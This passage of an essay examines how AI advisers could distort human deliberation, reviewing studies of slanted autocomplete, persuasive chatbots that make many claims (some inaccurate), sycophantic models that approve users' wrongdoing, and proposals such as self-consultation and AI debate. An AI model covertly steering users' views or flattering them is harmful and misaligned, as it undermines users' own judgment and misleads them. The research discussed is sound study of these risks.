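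Dai accepted that explicit reasoning might eventually reach correct judgments, given enough time and friendly people to talk to. But he thought it was often wrong before then, and that perhaps only a few people would ever get there. Intuition and argument also fail together when someone badly wants a conclusion to be true. He offered Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases in which people may have exploited such weaknesses in others. Shah agreed, on balance, that some arguments probably work on people the way adversarial examples work on machines. He added that inputs that fool one image classifier tend to fool others with different designs, so combining several mostly does not help. Nobody knows whether people share blind spots to the same extent. If they do, replacing one deliberator with a committee would add less safety than it seems to.

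One reader of Dai's posts pointed out a further difficulty with the analogy. A classifier that labels a cat as a toaster is wrong because the picture shows a cat. If a person's values are not meant to match anything external, it is unclear what it would mean for their output to be wrong. This is Enoch's problem with the watch again. People who believe in independent moral truths can answer it, but others have to rely on conflicts within the person, such as when someone can foresee that an experience would change their mind and objects to it in advance.

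To protect people from inputs they could not handle, Dai suggested that an AI could take its ultimate goals from simulated people who live in familiar, supportive surroundings where no one can manipulate them. Shah at first objected that sheltered people would be poor judges of situations they had never been in. He cited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who, in the account Shah quoted, had called waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique. Hitchens accepted an offer to be waterboarded to test his view, and he quickly changed his mind. He must have known beforehand that it was very unpleasant, so it isn't obvious what he learned. But an AI that relied on someone who had only read about waterboarding might have got the wrong answer.

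Christiano replied that idealized people are free to have any experience they think would improve their views. Dai added that, unlike the rest of us, they would not have to face strange new inputs before they were ready. Shah accepted this and withdrew the objection. Their reply answers the complaint that protection keeps people ignorant, but the deliberators must still judge their own readiness, using standards that the experience may change.

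Carlsmith complicates the Hitchens example by imagining machines that produce such intense bliss that people who try them regularly come to see time in the machine as the highest good. In both cases a very strong feeling changed someone's mind, but Hitchens seems to have learned something, while the machine's users seem more like addicts. The difference may lie in what the person thought beforehand. If Hitchens already condemned torture and doubted only that waterboarding was torture, the experience answered a question he had. The machine does more than answer a question, because someone who already knew that bliss feels good comes out caring less about everything else. This distinction helps only where we know the person's earlier standards. If Hitchens had thought that torture was justified whenever it worked, his change of mind would be harder to classify.

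### Selection: twenty true considerations

Ordinary reading can mislead even a deliberator who is cautious about extreme experiences. Suppose a question has ten true considerations on each side. Each consideration in favor has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, meaning it is 1.5 times as likely to hold if the answer is yes as if the answer is no. Each consideration against is equally strong in the other direction. A reader starts with a credence of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1, and treats the considerations as independent. They multiply the odds by 1.5 for each consideration they read in favor and divide by 1.5 for each one against.

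If the reader sees all twenty, the multiplications and divisions cancel out and they end where they began. If they see only the ten in favor, their odds become 1.5^10, or about 57.7 to 1, and their credence rises to 57.7/58.7, or about 0.98, even though they have read nothing false and have given each item its proper weight. A list with ten considerations in favor and six against might seem fair to most people, but it would still raise the reader's credence to about 0.84.

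A more careful reader would ask why they were seeing these items and not others. If they knew that the selector would show only supporting considerations, and that there are always about ten on each side, they would learn nothing from the list and should stay at 0.5. This is the correct response to biased selection, but it requires knowing how the selector works and roughly how much it leaves out. A deliberator who already knew that much about the subject would need a selector less.

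Biased selection strongly affected people's attitudes in the preregistered experiment described in *AI-Supported Information Seeking*. Participants used AI-supported search to read about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates in order of preference, and the experimenters varied whether the results favored or opposed it. A highly flattering tone had a separate, smaller effect. Participants who had already heard of ranked-choice voting were less affected, which fits the example, since they could supply some of the missing considerations themselves. People deliberating on a new moral question would all be more like the participants who had never heard of ranked-choice voting.

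### Order: two equal and opposite arguments

Showing people everything would solve the problem of selection if they had time to read it all, but it might not solve the problem of order. Suppose there are only two arguments, one with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor and the other equally strong against. A perfect Bayesian who starts at 0.5 and hears the favorable argument first goes up to 0.75 and then back to 0.5. If the unfavorable argument comes first, they go down to 0.25 and then back to 0.5.

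People commonly underweight evidence against a view they have already formed. Suppose a reader gives such evidence only half the weight it deserves. On a logarithmic scale, the weights of separate pieces of evidence add up. The first argument has a weight of ln 3, about 1.10, and the reader counts it in full because they have no view yet. The opposing argument should subtract 1.10 but subtracts only 0.55. The remaining 0.55 corresponds to odds of about 1.73 to 1, or a credence of 0.63. If the reader gets the same arguments in the opposite order, they finish at 0.37. Two such readers could therefore disagree after reading exactly the same material.

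The gap widens with more evidence. If this reader goes through all twenty considerations from the earlier example, they end at about 0.88 when the ten in favor come first and about 0.12 when the ten against come first. Alternating between the two sides doesn't change these results in this model. The first consideration tips the reader slightly to one side, and from then on they give full weight to everything on that side and half weight to everything on the other. Whoever chooses the first item therefore determines the reader's conclusion, even when the list is balanced.

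Real readers are less consistent than the model. Some people give extra weight to whatever they heard last, and a strong enough objection can overturn a first impression. The model still suggests a test, which is to give different people the same material in different orders and see whether their conclusions differ. A single deliberator cannot take that test, because the first reading would influence the second.

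### When an AI suggests the words

An AI system that suggests words to a writer combines selection and order unusually directly, because it puts certain considerations in front of people while they are still working out what they think. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote without help. The others had an assistant, built on the now very old language model GPT-3, that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media was good for society and to the other that it was bad. Writers could accept its suggestions word by word, ask for new ones or ignore them.

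Judges who read the posts sentence by sentence found that people with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media was good. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. The difference from the control group was half a standard deviation (d = 0.5). Convenience explains some of this, since people who wrote quickly moved further toward the assistant's side. But even those who spent four to six minutes on a five-sentence post shifted by d = 0.34.

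The writers then answered a survey without any assistance. In the control group, 35 percent agreed that social media was good for society, compared with 45 percent of those who had used the favorable assistant. The effects on these later opinions were d = 0.22 for the favorable assistant and d = 0.19 for the critical one. An effect of 0.22 is small. The average person who had used the favorable assistant was more favorable toward social media than about 59 percent of the control group, where 50 percent would mean no effect. The effect is still noticeable for a few minutes with a mediocre assistant, and a deliberator might use an assistant for years.

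Few of the writers noticed that the assistant's suggestions were slanted. Only 10 percent of those who shared its opinion found the suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable, and only about a fifth thought the assistant had influenced their argument.

Participants' writing leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence. Jakesch and colleagues would have expected opinions to move gradually, as arguments accumulated, if the assistant had persuaded people with good arguments. They suspect that its suggestions interrupted people's own thinking and led them to write things they might not have written otherwise, and that people then partly inferred their opinions from what they had written. The experiment could not confirm this. It also had no reliable record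 of participants' earlier opinions, because the researchers asked about them only at the end, when the assistant had already influenced how people remembered them.

A later study from the same research group, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, filled some of these gaps. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote alone, some wrote with an AI assistant that favored testing, and others read a fixed list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without the assistant. People who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 percent of assistant users who accepted none of its words. The assistant had a stronger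 effect than the list, which suggests that people's opinions depended on how the arguments reached them as well as on what the arguments were. This weakens the claim that information is safe.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with a biased assistant moved from their earlier positions toward the assistant's, while the control group did not. The researchers told some participants about the bias before they started and others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. This casts doubt on the assumption in the selection example that careful readers will discount a biased list once they know about the bias, because these participants had been told about it, at least in general terms.

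*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the example about order. The researchers interviewed 19 people about writing with AI and traced how ideas developed in 1,291 writing sessions. Writers often began reading suggestions before they had finished thinking of their own ideas, so the assistant's argument came first, and they then elaborated on it. Reading and judging suggestions took time they would otherwise have spent working out what to say. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

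Letting people edit AI-written text may not help much if they rarely do it. In the main study of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political propositions, and AI models turned those views into paragraphs. The researchers asked participants to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but participants changed only 23 percent of them, mostly in minor ways. Some of the unedited paragraphs may have been accurate. But people whose views are still forming have no settled opinion to check a paragraph against, and may take fluent text as what they had meant all along.

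None of this shows that AI suggestions permanently change anyone's values. The Williams-Ceci team measured only short-term effects, and nobody knows whether the shifts fade within weeks or build up with use. The experimenters also deliberately slanted their assistants on a single question, and most participants had little reason to think hard about it. Deliberators would have more time and more at stake, but their assistants would be far more capable than GPT-3 or GPT-4 and could influence every question the deliberators considered.

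If all the deliberators used the same assistant, their views might also shift in the same direction. Naaman made a similar point about elections in the Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, observing that changing 20,000 votes in Pennsylvania could be enough to change the outcome. A shared shift among deliberators would be hard to detect, because each would think the others had come to agree independently. Williams-Ceci and her colleagues could see the shift in their second experiment because they had a record of what people thought before using the assistant, and a control group that never used it.

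## AI advisers: persuasion, flattery and delegated judgment

A writing assistant influences people by suggesting text. A conversational adviser can also answer their objections, assure them that they were right, or give them a verdict when they ask for one. Researchers have measured all three on a large scale, though mostly over single conversations.

The results are easy to misread unless we ask what has changed in the person. Suppose Ana opposes tall buildings in her city, talks to an adviser about them, and then says in a survey that she supports them. Perhaps only her answer has changed, because she is repeating the adviser's verdict and will drop it by tomorrow. Perhaps her belief has changed, and she will still support tall buildings next month and vote accordingly. Or the conversation may have changed her standards of judgment. She might now be more willing to accept any argument with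 plenty of statistics, or to trust this adviser over her neighbors, and either change would affect her views on schools and taxes too.

Asking Ana about tall buildings again in a month would help show whether she had formed a belief or only given a passing answer. To find out whether her standards had changed, researchers would have to ask her about other subjects, or about which sources and arguments she trusts.

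### What makes an AI persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models. The model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

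Conversation was more persuasive than static text. GPT-4o shifted people's views 41 percent more in conversation than with a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 shifted them 52 percent more. In the study of standardized testing, an interactive assistant also had more influence than a fixed list of its arguments.

Larger models were more persuasive, but size was not the most important factor. A model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that were presumably equal in size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had given them different post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would persuade the listener. At every turn, the adviser drafted at least a dozen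 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model.

The researchers also gave the models different instructions. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values.

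Tailoring the case to the individual added only 0.43 points on average. This somewhat eases the fear that an adviser could win people over by modeling their habits of thought. But the models had at most a participant's starting opinion, a short written explanation of it and nine facts such as age and party, which is far less information than an adviser would have after talking with a deliberator every day for years.

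The number of factual claims a model made was the best predictor of persuasion. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. Overall, 81 percent of claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o the figure fell from 78 to 62 percent when the model was instructed to provide information. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and about 30 percent of the claims under those conditions were inaccurate.

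The falsehoods do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A plausible explanation for the falsehoods is that a model made to produce more and more facts runs out of true ones that support its case. If so, an adviser could become less truthful even if nobody wanted it to deceive.

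### Debate champions and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled, strongly motivated human persuaders. Its four experiments included 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 listeners, who were not told whether their partner was human. The first three covered ten British policy questions. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

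| Persuader | Number | Average shift toward the assigned position |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| AI | 6 models | About 13 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. They used more facts afterward, but the gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

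The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it was held to roughly their message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With the limits on length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Listeners also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. They felt less understood too, but that rating fell only about half as much.

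In the fourth experiment, the listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. On average, people who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked to human canvassers gave 7 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

Most of this influence faded. In September 2026 the researchers collected new ratings from 2,782 of the listeners who had discussed policy, usually about ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (plausibly anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up. In the 2025 experiments, 36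 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

Politeness toward the researchers would be unlikely to last ten months, so some people's beliefs probably did change. The average of 1.9 points may also hide larger changes in a few people. It would be the same if one listener in ten had moved by 19 points and the rest not at all. The other 11 points may reflect beliefs that changed and then drifted back, or answers people gave without believing them.

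Neither set of experiments tested whether people's standards changed, because the researchers asked for opinions only on the issue under discussion. Many listeners came back for conversations on other issues, so researchers could extend the design to check whether an hour with an AI that makes many claims quickly on one issue leaves people more easily persuaded by the number of claims on the next.

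In the experiments, listeners mostly kept the standards they already had, at least during the conversation, but those standards did not protect them from false claims. They responded to the quantity of claims, and false ones persuaded them about as well as true ones. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the listener's sense that the partner "lied or made things up".

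### Good reasons and persuasive reasons

Changing one's mind because someone has pointed out a relevant fact is a large part of deliberation, so not every successful persuasion is damage. In a 2024 study that followed participants for two months, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory on hearing the evidence against it has become better informed, much as Fred would be if he looked inside the boxes. A deliberator who refused ever to be persuaded by an adviser would keep mistakes that the adviser could have corrected.

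The results on instructions give this view some support. Facts persuaded people more than storytelling or appeals to their moral outlook did, roughly as one would hope of reasonable listeners. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that persuasive AI could leave citizens better informed, depending on how accurate it is and what it replaces. Much ordinary political advocacy is also selective or misleading.

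However, the same method also works in the other direction. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Costello and others which found that language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. The two conversations could feel much alike to the listener, because in each a patient and well-informed partner answers every doubt with something specific.

Being convinced by a very persuasive adviser is poor evidence that the adviser is right, because the same adviser could often convince people of something false. In the 2026 experiments, 48 percent of the people who began by opposing a position supported it after talking to the AI. Suppose an adviser wins over that share of opponents when its position is correct, but only 36 percent (an invented figure) when it is wrong. Being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of 48/36, or 1.33. Someone who started at even odds should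 be about 57 percent confident, but most people who have just been convinced of something feel much surer than that.

A listener can examine the arguments as well as notice that they worked. Participants had a median of 14 minutes, while deliberators might have years to look up each claim, consult people who disagree and hear a rival adviser argue the other side. This seems a strong reply for claims about housing costs or hospital waiting times, but a weaker one for a claim like "a painless death does not harm the animal that dies". Nobody can look that up, so a deliberator has to rely on whether the steps of the argument seem right, and a skilled persuader influences that judgment.

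Deliberators could at least insist on a slower adviser. The experiment with human-length messages suggests that this would remove most of the AI's advantage over a good human debater, though an adviser that makes fewer claims is not necessarily more honest. It is also uncertain why speed mattered. Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that the AI's effects faded faster than those of human persuaders. Faster fading would be expected if the AI had simply overwhelmed people before they could object, because opinions that people adopt without much thought tend not to last.

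### Flattery

A flatterer's influence is harder to notice, because it makes people surer of an opinion they already hold. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for AI models' tendency to agree too readily with their users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied a form of it in which the model approves of the user's conduct. For example, a user worries that they behaved badly, and the model replies that they did what was right for them. The reply contradicts the user but still tells them what they would like to hear.

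They first measured how common this was in 11 models from 2025 or earlier. The models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where members judge one another's disputes, using only posts whose writers the members had found to be in the wrong. The models sided with those writers in 51 percent of cases. Newer models may behave differently.

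Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either approved of what they had done or agreed with the forum that they were at fault. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds of live chat. Afterwards, everyone rated on a seven-point scale how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, such as by apologizing or changing their behavior.

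People with the approving AI were more convinced they were right, by 2.0 and 1.5 points in the imagined disputes and by 1.0 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to make amends, by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had read disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read approving ones. This may be partly because the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which is another example of the selection problem.

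We cannot tell how much of these differences came from flattery and how much from a critic who condemned everybody. According to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one model in the live chats was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite of all three. There was no neutral adviser, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. Nor did anyone establish who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologize. The live experiment does establish that people's views of their own conduct followed the adviser's, whether it had been told to approve or condemn.

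Cheng and colleagues did not contact participants again later, so their experiments are weaker evidence about beliefs than the work on political persuasion. But they also asked participants about the adviser, which makes the experiments more informative about standards, since a conversation that raises people's trust in a flatterer changes a small part of their standards. Participants rated the approving replies roughly 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. They also trusted the approving model more, both as a competent adviser and as a moral one, and were 13 percent more inclined to return to it with similar questions.

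These people may have been applying a sensible standard they already had, since agreement can be a sign of good judgment. Suppose someone thinks it 70 percent likely that they were in the right. They think their adviser is equally likely to be a good judge, who is correct nine times in ten, or to be answering at random. A good judge would tell them they were right with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and a random one with probability 0.5. Hearing that they were right should therefore raise their confidence that the adviser is a good judge from 50 to about 57 percent. But if the alternative to a good judge is a flatterer who always approves, the same answer should lower it to about 40 percent. The participants' trust makes sense if flattery did not occur to them. Cheng and colleagues report in the preprint that people described the approving model as objective or fair about as often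 as others described the disapproving one that way.

When people were told that a reply came from an AI, they trusted it less and thought it worse than when they believed a person had written it, but it affected their judgment of the dispute just as much.

The greatest risk to deliberators probably lies in how they choose advisers. Suppose a group tries ten advisers each year and keeps the ones its members trust most. Each choice will look reasonable to the members, but after several years they may have only advisers who agree with them. Long deliberation also requires people to admit that conclusions they reached years ago, and perhaps built much on, were wrong. After a single conversation, the participants in these experiments became less willing to do something similar.

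### Handing over the verdict

An adviser may take over someone's judgment just by being useful, without persuasion or flattery. A person who finds it right about medicines, contracts and train times will naturally begin to ask it about other things, including questions on which they cannot check its answers.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. (Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.) They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not true to their own values, or their actions do not fit those values.

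They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort their beliefs. It might pressure them into putting economic needs above protecting nature when that is not what they care about, which would distort their value judgment. Or it might draft a public comment for them that misstates their position, so that their actions no longer express their views.

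The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone's values were, so they mostly measured the potential for these distortions. Another Claude model graded this potential in each conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe. For value judgments, a moderate case might be a user who regularly asks the AI whether they are a good person, and a severe case might be a user who trusts only the AI's ethical guidance. More than 95 percent of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's. This is a loose test, because random grades would fall within one level more than 60 percent of the time if the human grades were spread evenly.

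Severe potential for distorted beliefs was rare, appearing in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For value judgments and for actions, the rate was between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software. Deliberation about values is more like a conversation about relationships than one about software, so the overall rate, which includes many programming conversations, probably understates the risk for deliberators.

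In the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments, almost all the users had asked for a moral verdict, such as whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. The AI gave one, often labeling people it knew only from the user's account, and the users rarely pushed back. Some people who had handed over their actions to the AI sent messages it had written and regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

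Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Ratings were well below average where the transcript suggested that users had actually acted or judged against their own values. But the researchers identified such cases partly by looking for expressions of regret, so low ratings were to be expected. They would not have counted a user who had adopted the AI's values and was pleased with them.

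The same difficulty affects the finding that none of the 1.5 million conversations contained a demonstrably distorted value judgment. The method could detect a distortion only if the user recognized it and said so before the conversation ended. Sharma and colleagues point out that people can lose themselves in a relationship for years before they notice.

These transcripts mostly record users changing an answer, or reaching a first answer where they had none. Someone asks whether they should forgive their brother, the AI says no, and the conversation ends. We can't tell whether the user believed this the following week. A user who says they trust only the AI's ethical guidance is describing a worrying standard of judgment. But the researchers saw each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether talking to the AI had led the person to think this way or whether they already had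 a habit of deferring to someone.

Using a person's own values as the measure also creates a problem. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI that substitutes its own judgments risks disempowering them, even if it is well-intentioned. This rule is reasonable for an assistant with millions of users, but a deliberator may be asking whether their values are the right ones. If an adviser tells them that they care too little about strangers, and they come to agree, the change might be a distortion, or it might be what they were deliberating to achieve. The reader in a slaveholding society who was moved by a memoir also made a judgment that did not fit the values they started with.

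### Advice over months and years

None of these researchers studied people receiving months or years of advice about their own values, as a deliberator would. The persuasion experiments followed people for up to ten months, but those people had only one or a few conversations, on matters such as public policy. Cheng and colleagues studied single encounters. Sharma and colleagues had enough data to see rare events but could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next.

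We cannot infer the effect of repeated conversations from how quickly the effect of a single one fades. Suppose each conversation moves someone 10 points toward the adviser's view, and 40 percent of any shift remains after a month. With one conversation a month, the total shift would level off at about 17 points just after each conversation, falling to about 7 before the next. With one a week and the same rate of fading, it would level off at more than 50 points just after each conversation. This model is crude. Later conversations might add less because the person has heard the arguments before, or more because they have come to trust the adviser. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the open questions.

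Answering this question for values would require the same kind of earlier record and control group that revealed the shift in the second autocomplete experiment. Researchers would also have to follow both groups for several years, asking whom they trusted and what they thought about subjects the adviser had never raised. Such a trial could show that the advised group now judged differently, but whether they judged better would still be a matter of opinion, and the two groups might by then disagree about it.

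## Debating AIs and copies of the deliberator

An adviser gives a deliberator arguments and opinions that someone or something else produced. Two procedures aim to extend the range of questions a person can settle without asking them to trust an outsider. In self-consultation, the person's only advisers are copies of themselves or, more realistically, predictions of what such copies would say. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and the person decides which one won. In both cases, the hope is that the person can reach conclusions far beyond their unaided ability without changing how they judge.

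### Asking oneself for help

In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano imagines spending a few days on a question with the help of an oracle. He can ask it any other question, and it immediately gives the answer he would have reached by spending the same few days on that question with the same oracle.

This sounds circular, so it is easier to follow in stages. Let J₀(q) be the answer a person gives to question q without help. J₁(q) is the answer they give when they may put other questions to J₀, that is, to copies of themselves who have no help. In general, Jₙ₊₁(q) is the answer they give when they may consult Jₙ.

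Suppose someone knows the rules of chess and recognizes checkmate, but cannot look ahead. To find out whether White can force a win, the person at the first stage tries each legal move and asks J₀ whether the result is checkmate. At the second stage they ask J₁ about the position after each move, and so on. Each stage extends the search by one move, though each copy only lists moves and compares answers. With enough stages, a beginner could judge every position perfectly.

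The number of copies grows quickly. If each copy asks ten questions and there are six stages of questions, the final answer depends on the work of 1,111,111 copies. If each works for three days, they would spend more than 9,000 years in total, though no single copy would live through more than three days.

Christiano himself defines considered judgment as a fixed point, without stages. He writes R[J] for the answers a person would give with access to an oracle J, and he counts J as the person's considered judgment if R[J] = J, so that reflecting further with the oracle's help would not change the answers. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists if the oracle may answer at random. The trick question "Will the oracle answer no to this question?" shows why randomness is necessary. If J₀ answers no, a person who consults J₀ will answer yes, the next will answer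 no, and the answers will keep alternating. An oracle that says yes half the time is stable, because a person who consults it will also say yes half the time.

A stable answer may still be terrible. Christiano's worst case is a "virus", an answer V that leads anyone who reads it to give V as their own answer to whatever they were working on. If the oracle always answers V, the person does too, which satisfies the definition. He thinks anything so extreme is unlikely, partly because people can answer some questions without the oracle. Milder cases are easier to imagine, such as two doubtful moral claims that each seem right to someone who has just accepted the other. The staged version is safer in this respect because all its answers ultimately depend on answers that people gave without help.

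Nobody can consult a million copies of themselves, so Christiano replaces the copies with predictions. A program keeps a log of questions and answers and predicts what the person would say next. In 99 percent of cases, it uses its prediction. In the other 1 percent, the person works on the question for a few days, using the program's predictions as the oracle, and the program adds the result to its log. If the program predicts perfectly, it gives the answers the person would give with the help of those same answers, as the definition requires.

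*Approval-directed bootstrapping* applies the same scheme to actions. Arthur, an AI system, chooses actions according to how a person, Hugh, would rate them. Hugh can consult Arthur while deciding on a rating, and he also oversees the help Arthur gives him, again with Arthur's assistance. Arthur learns from the ratings Hugh actually gives. At first Arthur is not much help, but as it improves, Hugh can give better-informed ratings, and Arthur then learns from those.

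### Where copies fail

Self-consultation seems to introduce no outside values, because every answer is one the person would have given. It also seems to protect the person's standards of judgment from drift. Each copy starts fresh, works for a few days and stops, so nobody spends years under an adviser's influence.

But a copy that starts fresh inherits only what earlier copies wrote down. A commenter on *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* pointed out, about a related scheme, that hearing an argument changes people in ways they find hard or impossible to put into words. Self-consultation loses those changes, so it may not end up where a person thinking continuously would have. The reader who learned from a memoir to take enslaved people's testimony seriously could write that conclusion down, but the next copy, who hasn't read the memoir, might well reject it. Self-consultation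 may therefore keep the judge fixed partly by preventing moral learning.

Christiano raises a more basic doubt, which is that unlimited self-consultation would not give a four-year-old sensible views on political economy. He thinks adults may have passed a threshold that the child has not, because they know to ask how to approach a question and a few days gives them time to use the answer. His clearest evidence is that most adults would probably play perfect chess with unlimited self-consultation. But the rules of chess determine who has won, and we have no such rule for telling whether adults have passed the threshold in ethics.

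Copies also share blind spots. Suppose people answer a certain kind of question wrongly 20 percent of the time. If nine people make their mistakes independently, a majority will be wrong only about 2 percent of the time, but if nine copies of one person all go wrong on the same questions, the majority will still be wrong 20 percent of the time.

Panels of language models have shown a similar weakness. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instructed some models to hold true beliefs about a technical topic and others to hold false ones, then had them discuss a disputed claim. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 51 to 48 percent, which could be chance. In panels of seven drawn from several models, it rose from 58 to 64 percent. Copies in a minority with the right answer gave it up about twice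 as often as copies in a minority with the wrong answer. The mixed panels showed the reverse pattern. A person's own copies would resemble one another even more than these did, since they would also start with the same beliefs.

The predictions can be wrong where accuracy matters most. In Christiano's first version, the program practices on random questions, nearly all of which are gibberish. It could predict 99.999 percent of the answers correctly and still be wrong about every question that makes sense. His second version draws the practice questions from the program's prediction of what people will ask. This should help with common questions. But a deliberator's hardest moral questions will be rare and unlike earlier ones, so the log will contain few examples of how the person answers them.

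An error of this kind would be a foreign influence that looked like the person's own view. In the comments on the same post, Christiano defended using aids that nobody has fully analyzed. He would trust his future self's reasoning even if that self used a toaster or a relativity textbook made by an ordinary, competent person. His critic replied that we have long experience with textbooks and know they rarely mislead readers permanently. Nobody has comparable experience with deliberating through machines that imitate people for a few minutes or days at a time.

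Having many copies also makes it easier to find inputs that mislead all of them. A person with a million copies could examine a million arguments and keep the most convincing. If one argument in 100,000 is wrong but irresistible to this person, the search will turn up about ten of them, and the argument kept will probably be one of those ten. Christiano recognizes the danger and suggests asking, before reading an answer, whether looking at it would lead him into a mistake. But some copy has to look at the answer to reply, and that copy has the same weaknesses. He is optimistic that careful copies can remove errors faster than they introduce them. This is possible, but it depends on how reliable a few days of one person's thinking is.

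### How debate works

Debate is meant to guard against misleading arguments by rewarding an opponent for attacking them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The systems choose their own answers, so both may defend the same one.

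Suppose a judge is deciding where to go on vacation, and two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate the choice. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the judge had stopped after Alice's objection, they would have ruled out Bali for a bad reason. Without help, they might not have thought of the passport at all.

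The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, honesty is the best strategy, and AI systems that practice debating themselves should learn to be honest. Irving and colleagues treat it as an empirical claim, which might hold for some judges and questions but not others.

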